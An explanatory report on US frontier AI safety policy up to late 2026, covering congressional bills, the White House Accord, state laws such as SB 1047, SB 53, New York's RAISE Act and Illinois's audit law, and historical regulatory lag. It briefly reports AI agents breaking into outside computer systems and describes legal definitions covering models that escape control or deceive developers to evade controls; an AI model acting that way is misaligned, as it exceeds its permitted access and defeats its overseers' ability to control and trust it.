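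- In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. It would treat a state AI law as pre-empted where the law conflicts with federal regulation.

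Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected to headlines saying that the December order had blocked state laws, because a president cannot do that alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC made the same argument about the order and later about the FTC's statement. No court has settled the question, but legal threats can influence states even without a ruling. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, though it is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to the change.

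After a year and a half of attempts, Congress has still not pre-empted state AI laws. The more recent bills would at least set federal safety rules in exchange.

### Safety bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed binding rules for frontier developers since 2023, when Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal called for licences for advanced models. The table lists the main proposals of the last 15 months and draws largely on a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). R, D and I stand for Republican, Democrat and independent.

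| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Make advanced models go through an Energy Department testing programme before release | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits, safety assessments and incident reports; allow emergency orders against a model | Introduced in the House, July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
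| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers, September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Require safety frameworks and incident reports; add penalties and emergency powers | Outline published, November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D) | Make companies able to shut their systems down, and let the government order it | Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
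| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place | Planned |

None of these has become law, and none appears to have reached a floor vote in either chamber. Most of the proposals for testing, audits and incident reports have sponsors from both parties. Only Democrats and Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, lead the proposals for a ban or a pause.

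The FRONTIER Act was the most developed attempt at a compromise. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, but would require much more of them. An independent auditor would check the developer's work. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, though they would keep their powers over other subjects, such as the protection of minors. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

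Anthropic has given members of Congress its own private draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would also require testing, outside reviews and incident reports, and override some state laws. But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but could delay the government in an emergency. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in where these limits are set.

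Under both of these bills, a company may go ahead unless the government can show that a model is dangerous. Sanders and Casar reverse this for the most advanced systems. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, and companies already use models to speed up their own research. If meeting that criterion alone were enough, the ban could cover models already on sale.

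Other proposals focus less on testing models. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable when their AI agents hack someone. The Democrat Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, and would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), her framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company". Its federal tests for high-risk systems address safety, but the framework is at least as much an attempt to break up concentrated corporate power.

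### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House. He and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes from the text:

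1. to run internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
2. to have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. to have an independent committee of its board oversee the process and receive the reports.

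The accord directly addresses frontier AI risk. Its most valuable part is probably the outside auditor, because companies still do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can presumably choose an auditor it likes. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four undertakings sets a level of risk at which the company must delay a model.

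The accord also has no legal force. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (quoted in ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and supporters of a law can now point out that the president and six companies have endorsed audits in principle.

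The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which has no direct effect on safety. An earlier and more relevant order, from June 2026, told officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers. Under the administration's approach, CAISSI has a role in testing models before release.

### A task force and several inquiries

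On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. The report should therefore arrive in early 2027.

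According to media accounts of its charter, the task force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards to the government. Recommending this would be a real change of policy. The task force can recommend rules to Trump but appears to have no power to impose them. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, complained that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

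The FTC may have more immediate power over the companies. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The FTC can take action against companies that deceive their customers, which could in principle give voluntary promises some force. For example, a company that advertised independent audits but never had them might face a deception case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is in charge of investigating these companies while helping write the administration's policy on them.

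Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing. In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. An inquiry can force companies to disclose information, but it cannot by itself set a safety standard.

### Since the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-author, hoped to pass an AI bill from that summer while the old Congress was still sitting. The bill would give the testing centre a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget.

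On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. A floor would address the complaint that pre-emption weakens safety rules, but the industry would gain much less than it hoped, because companies would still face different rules in different states.

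*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day, and the outline takes the same view of state laws. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that companies building the most powerful systems should have to show "they've done their homework", and that the bill left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

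House members also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. It has two Democratic chairs, one Republican chair and more than two dozen members, who want to help write bills and advise Congress quickly after AI incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

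On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further than what Baker Botts had described a few weeks earlier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his proposals include requiring risk assessments before training, letting the government block unsafe models, and possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

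The measures with the most momentum in the old Congress concerned electricity costs and chip exports, not the safety of frontier models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the defence bill. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its own chip restrictions to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Chip limits may slow frontier development in China, but they do not make American models safer.

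### Aim, force and durability

The federal government has focused on severe AI risks more than its reputation suggests. Biden's reporting duty, the testing centre, parts of the Action Plan, the accord and the leading bills all deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which shows a continuing interest in frontier AI risk. But the Trump administration has also put a lot of effort into removing state laws and speeding up development, so safety is one of several aims, and often not the first.

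The federal record on binding rules is poor. No federal law requires a frontier developer to test a model for catastrophic risks, let an outsider examine it or report a dangerous incident. The administration defends this mainly by pointing to China. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton telling The Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", and WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he rejected calls for a pause because other countries would carry on. The administration also argues that rules written too early will hold back innovation. This second argument has some merit, because Congress changes laws slowly and a threshold based on training operations could become a poor guide to danger as methods improve.

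Critics respond that the companies' own incidents show why promises are not enough. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself". She and Trahan see the administration's position as worse because the administration is also attacking state laws when there is no federal law to replace them.

The China argument seems much stronger against a pause than against audits or incident reports, which need not take much time. The administration also can't easily call audits premature after Trump signed an accord that promises them. The remaining dispute is whether a company should be able to skip the audit, or ignore its result, without breaking the law. The critics have the better case on that question, although a badly written law could still do harm.

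How long a measure lasts depends on who made it and how. The duty Biden imposed ended after the presidency changed hands, while the testing centre has survived under two new names, with less independence. Trump's orders remain in force after the election, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out, but the next president could cancel them just as quickly. A statute would last longer, but to pass one, Democrats will need some Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

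## What have US states done?

American states passed more than a hundred AI laws in 2025, but most dealt with topics such as deepfakes, chatbots for children or the government's own use of AI. In July 2026 Illinois became only the third state, after California and New York, to adopt a broad law on frontier AI safety, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws are milder than SB 1047, the Californian bill that started the debate, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed.

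### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. CalMatters' *SB 1047* reproduces the official digest of the final text, under which a developer would have had to:

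- be able to shut the model down completely, and have a written safety protocol, before starting to train it;
- keep the model off the market if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm";
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, and show the Attorney General the full protocol and audit report on request.

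Critical harms included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). A new state board would have had to approve updates to the definition of a covered model. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum fine at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

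The second duty was the most important. The company would have judged the risk first, but the Attorney General could have sued it for releasing a model that was too dangerous, without waiting for a disaster.

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The state's Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, saying it would have held back AI and endangered California's position as the global centre of innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. After winning some amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for the bill and promised after the veto to keep working on AI safety legislation.

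The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists members by name only. Matching the names to parties gives this result:

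| Assembly vote on SB 1047 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| For | 46 | 2 |
| Against | 7 | 9 |
| Not voting | 9 | 6 |

Most Republicans who voted opposed the bill, but Democrats cast nearly half of the votes against it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. The bill would also, he said, apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.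 He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

The point about small models has some merit, and Biden's executive order had addressed it with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The point about high-risk settings fits problems such as biased hiring software much better than frontier AI risk. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if the only product that uses it is a homework app. A year later, Newsom signed a law that again used the amount of training computation to determine which models it covered. The new law placed much lighter duties on companies, which suggests that the duties in SB 1047 were at least as big an obstacle as the threshold.

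### The laws that followed

The new law was SB 53, also by Wiener. Its sponsors (in California, outside organisations that promote a bill) included Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of the groups that had campaigned for SB 1047 (Senate floor analysis, California Legislature, 2025). Earlier proposals had included a "kill switch" and outside audits, but Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that SB 53 has neither.

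The table compares it with the later laws. Where the table gives a minimum number of Republicans, either the votes in favour outnumbered the chamber's Democrats or the roll call lists Republicans in favour.

| Law | Companies covered | Main duties | Penalties | Start | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Assembly: 59 for, at least 2 of them Republicans. Senate: 29–8 |
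| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Similar, for models developed or operated in New York | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; help pay for a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Senate: 58–1 on the amendments, at least 17 Republicans for |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit and incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 | House: 110–0, at least 32 Republicans for. Senate: 52–5, at least 12 Republicans for |
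| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register with the state and meet standards of independence; optional state recognition | None for a developer that has no audit | SB 813 January 2027; AB 1405 registration January 2029, though the governor has ordered faster work | SB 813's first Senate vote: 31–7, at least 1 Republican for |

The voting figures come from LegiScan's *CA SB53*, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* and FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*. Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, two Republicans who had voted against SB 1047, voted for SB 53. The laws had Republican support in these states, but Democrats controlled all three legislatures and could have passed them without it.

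New York's RAISE Act has two versions, which are easy to confuse. In June 2025 the legislature passed the first, which the Democrat Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the final version (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), which omits the ban.

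The amendments also defined large developers by revenue instead of computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law has no outside audits or whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than first proposed. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker duties to pressure from the technology industry.

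But New York added to California's model by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them. If frontier models change quickly, an office that can fill in details without a new statute may be more useful than a stricter law that soon goes out of date.

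Illinois used the same template but restored the third-party audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states. According to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unsettled standards and effects on open-source work.

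California's 2026 AI auditing laws regulate auditors but don't require AI companies to have audits. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), AB 1405 regulates who may sell audits of compliance with state law. An auditor may not have a financial interest that would compromise its objectivity, check its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds an optional higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers have an incentive to hire an auditor because an audit can help limit their legal liability for harm.

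The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because it feared another set of state-specific standards, while OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. He also asked experts how to strengthen the state's safety laws. His order raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Almost exactly two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement.

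### From a safety framework to an audit

Under SB 53, a company that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and is training a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold must first publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it will do to reduce that risk, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and who inside the company makes sure this happens.

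A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition closely fits frontier AI risk, but the company, rather than the state, decides which test results count as too dangerous.

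When the company releases the model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. By default, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. A company can use a powerful model for months before selling it, and without these summaries the public would hear nothing about the risks during that time.

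The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering loss of control or stolen weights that lead to death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may therefore not count. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger they think the company is hiding.

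The last step is an audit, which only Illinois requires. From 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether the company has followed its framework. If a company has committed to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the test results. But the audit measures a company against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A company with a vague framework would find it easier to pass than one with precise commitments.

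None of these steps gives an official the power to forbid a release or order a company to switch a model off. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a company publishes nothing, makes false statements, hides an incident or breaks its own framework. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that qualifies as large. A company that published a lax framework, followed it and released a dangerous model might break none of these rules. The state could still try more general laws, such as those on public nuisance, but they were not written for this and would be slow to use before anyone was hurt. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases was meant to cover this kind of release.

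### Little enforcement so far

An early dispute under SB 53 shows that enforcement can depend heavily on how a company words its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the passage was ambiguous. To settle such a dispute, a regulator or court would have to interpret a document that the company wrote and can change, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

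There is no well-known case of a fine under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Courts have not settled whether states may regulate frontier models in this way. The best-known lawsuits concern other laws, including the Colorado statute that xAI and the Justice Department challenged before the state replaced it. In December 2025 xAI also sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law forced it to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026. A company could make a similar free-speech argument against SB 53, because most of that law's requirements are to publish information.

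New York has tried to reduce another legal risk, which is that a court will rule that the state is regulating business outside its borders. It limited the RAISE Act to models developed or operated in New York, and MultiState thinks this may help.

### A real floor, or existing practice in legal form?

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have essentially created a national framework. A developer is unlikely to write a worse safety framework for other states, and anyone can read a document it publishes in California. California also has unusual reach because 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based there, according to Newsom's veto message.

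Sceptics reply that the leading companies were already doing most of this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, and had made voluntary promises about them at the Seoul summit. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because, it said, the bill would formalise what responsible developers already did. It added that, without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back.

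That last point seems to be the best answer to the sceptics. A legal duty to publish matters even when companies already do so, because they can no longer stop quietly when a rival gets ahead. The laws also require confidential reports on internal use and protect whistleblowers, which goes beyond what voluntary frameworks guaranteed. However, they set a minimum standard for openness but only a very low one for safety, and they do not prevent companies from weakening the contents of their frameworks.

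Illinois's audit requirement is less likely to have only codified existing practice. The industry fought it and helped remove an audit requirement from New York's law, which it would have had little reason to do if companies had already been paying independent auditors to check their frameworks every year. OpenAI, however, opposed SB 1047 and then supported the audit laws in Illinois and California. Its view of regulation may have changed, but the bills also changed, from banning dangerous releases to checking whether a company keeps its own promises.

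### What Republican-led states have done

Republican-led states have also regulated AI, mostly to prevent other harms:

- **Texas** passed HB 149 in 2025. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse material.
- **Utah** passed rules in 2025 for chatbots that offer mental health support, which must tell users that they are not human.
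- **Tennessee** passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate a musician's voice without permission.
- **Montana** passed a "right to compute" law in 2025 that limits how far the state may restrict computing. It also makes operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI adopt a risk management policy.

Montana's requirement comes closest to addressing frontier AI risk, but it applies to whoever runs a power station or water system, not to the company that built the model. Texas's ban depends on intent, so it would not cover a developer whose model helped a terrorist if the developer did not intend it to.

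Utah came closest to joining California and New York in regulating frontier developers. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told Utah's legislators it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not become law.

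## Did governments act faster on AI than on earlier technologies?

California adopted SB 53 almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That looks slow compared with the pace of new model releases, but very fast compared with aviation, where Congress waited until 23 years after the first powered flight to regulate it. Which impression is right depends heavily on the dates chosen for the start and end of the regulatory lag.

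### Notes from 2013

In June 2013 the pseudonymous writer Gwern compiled notes on how quickly Western governments respond to new technology. He distinguished lag, the time a government takes to respond, from "regulatory delay", where a workable technology has to wait for official permission, as a new drug does. Most software needs no permission, so he expected AI to be subject to lag. He found very little research on the length of typical lags, because most studies looked at heavily regulated industries such as insurance, so he estimated some himself from press reports and legal articles.

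One of his cases was computer hacking, which grew out of tricks played on the telephone network. Hobbyists learned in the mid-1960s to make free calls with a tone generator called a blue box, and by 1971 Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak were selling them. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, about 20 years after hobbyists started using blue boxes. Serious enforcement took about 25 years. It is usually dated to Operation Sundevil, a Secret Service investigation that became public in 1990.

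High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, shows even more clearly how much the measured lag depends on the dates chosen. Gwern dated its feasibility to 1998, but it stayed marginal until about 2005. On 6 May 2010 American share prices briefly fell by about 9% in the "flash crash". On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that made exchanges halt trading in certain shares when their prices moved too fast. The rules came twelve years after the technology became feasible, about five years after it became widely used, and five weeks after the crash. They began as a six-month trial, and Congress had still passed no law when Gwern was writing, so on a stricter definition of a government response the lag had not yet ended.

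He also looked at self-driving cars. Several finished a desert race run by the Pentagon's research agency in 2005. Nevada passed the first law on them six years later, in 2011, but it mainly required officials to write rules for testing and licensing, and left open who would be liable after a crash.

Gwern concluded that governments respond at roughly the pace of political cycles, and that AI could become very powerful over five years or more without any meaningful political control. Five years after ChatGPT's release is November 2027. The EU already has legal powers over frontier developers, so the prediction looks too pessimistic for Europe. It is still defensible if the only controls that count as meaningful are those that have visibly changed what a developer does.

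A reader of the notes added aviation to the comparison. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the US Air Commerce Act became law on 20 May 1926, after industry leaders had asked for federal safety rules to win the public's confidence. The reader dated Britain's first regulation to 1920 and the Soviet Union's to 1921, which gives a lag of 17 to 23 years across the three countries. Another comment was a proposal to measure the lag from the first dangerous use. For small drones, that might be the first year a civilian could buy, for under $3,000, a drone able to carry a small bomb, however few people owned one.

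### Earlier technologies, timed twice

Other historical cases show the same problem. The table gives two defensible measurements for each.

| Technology | One measurement | Lag | Another measurement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (US) | First flight to first federal law | 23 years | First flight to a dedicated agency | 55 years |
| Nuclear power (US) | First reactor to first law | 4 years | First reactor to an independent safety regulator | 33 years |
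| Recombinant DNA (US) | First experiments to official guidelines | About 3 years | First experiments to a dedicated federal statute | Congress never passed one |
| Electricity (US) | First power station to buried wires in New York | About 7 years | First power station to a national code | 15 years |
| Cars | First petrol car to Britain's red flag law | About −20 years | First petrol car to US federal safety standards | About 80 years |

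The figures for aviation and nuclear power come from *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, which also gives 58 years between the first telephone patent and the creation of the Federal Communications Commission. Nuclear power was regulated quickly partly because it began as a government project. International control of nuclear technology took longer. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, dates the International Atomic Energy Agency to 1957 and the non-proliferation treaty to 1968, 12 and 23 years after the first use of an atomic bomb.

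Recombinant DNA is the best-known example of a fast response. Scientists began joining DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, paused some experiments for fear of creating dangerous microbes, and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines in 1976. Researchers who broke them could lose their grants, but the guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. According to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025), the industry had already adopted many of the precautions by the time formal rules arrived. The conditions were also unusual, because the scientists were a small group of academics who worried about legal liability and knew that Congress was considering its own law.

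Governments responded to the dangers of electricity sooner than one might expect. Clarke and Cooke (2022) report in *The 'Old AI'* that the British Parliament asked engineers for fire-safety rules in 1882, the year the first commercial power station opened in New York. After a lineman died in overhead wires above a crowd in Manhattan, New York made companies bury their high-voltage lines in 1889 and 1890. A US national code followed in 1897, but professional bodies wrote it, and it became the basis for government rules only later. Neither author is a historian, and one thinks the paper more likely than not contains an important error.

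Cars are the oddest case, because the first rules came before the technology. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle. Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 that lasted two years, and Parliament repealed Britain's requirement in 1896. Yet Congress did not order federal safety standards for cars until 1966.

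### From ChatGPT to enforcement

For AI, the usual starting point is 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| Where the clock stops | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT under existing privacy law | March 2023 | 4 |
| China's rules on generative AI take effect | August 2023 | 8½ |
| President Biden signs his executive order | October 2023 | 11 |
| The EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
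| The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 32 |
| California adopts SB 53 | September 2025 | 34 |
| The EU can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 44 |
| Congress passes a law on frontier AI safety | Not yet | 48 so far |

Italy was fastest because its data protection authority could use powers it already had under the EU's privacy regulation. China built on its earlier rules for algorithms and deepfakes, and Biden used a statute from the Korean War. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this reasoning much further, arguing that general law already covers new technologies, that courts can adapt it case by case, and that legislators should not chase each invention. On that view, AI's regulatory lag is close to zero. But the dates of specific rules are a better measure of the response to frontier AI risk, because courts usually act after someone has suffered harm,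 and no general law required developers to test whether a model could help with biological weapons.

The EU acted more slowly than the 20 months between ChatGPT's release and the AI Act's entry into force suggest. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so it took 39 months to enter into force and 63 to become enforceable against developers of general-purpose models. At that pace, an Act proposed on the day ChatGPT came out would have entered into force around the end of February 2026. But the 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and the negotiators drafted a chapter on them only after ChatGPT became popular. That chapter, the most relevant to frontier AI, is therefore largely a response to ChatGPT, though the EU could add it quickly only because the Act was already being negotiated.

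*Exploring Known Unknowns* measures this more systematically. For six AI milestones, it records the first official recognition and the first binding rule in China, the EU, the US and the UK up to the end of 2025. China was fastest on every completed milestone, with rules 8.5 months after ChatGPT and 5 months after GPT-4. Both figures seem to refer to the same rules, though, and GPT-4 came out later than ChatGPT, so the shorter figure doesn't mean that Chinese officials had sped up. The article notes a similar effect in its EU data. It also counts the EU's 2021 proposal as recognising ChatGPT 19 months in advance, which is generous because the proposal did not cover general-purpose models. Its medians are hard to use because it gives China's as 10.2 months in one place and 31 in another.

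It also found that by the end of 2025 none of the four had binding rules specifically for biological AI tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes and was then about five years old. Governments had responded much faster to chatbots than to these tools, which may matter more for biological weapons.

### Comparing like with like

The 20-month figure for AI starts when a product reached a mass audience, while the 23-year figure for aviation starts with the Wright brothers' first flight. A fair comparison would use the same kind of starting point for both.

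GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it worried about misuse, is a reasonable choice for an early demonstration of language models. The AI Act entered into force about five and a half years after the first stage, and became enforceable against general-purpose models after seven and a half. Regulation of American aviation took 23 years from an early demonstration. If we instead count from wide use, which for aviation might mean around 1920, when stunt pilots were touring the country, aviation's lag shrinks to about six years. AI's shrinks to 20 months to the Act, or 44 to enforcement. Both starting dates are debatable, but AI was regulated faster in each matched comparison. The smallest gap, between six years and 44 months, is much less dramatic than the raw figures suggest.

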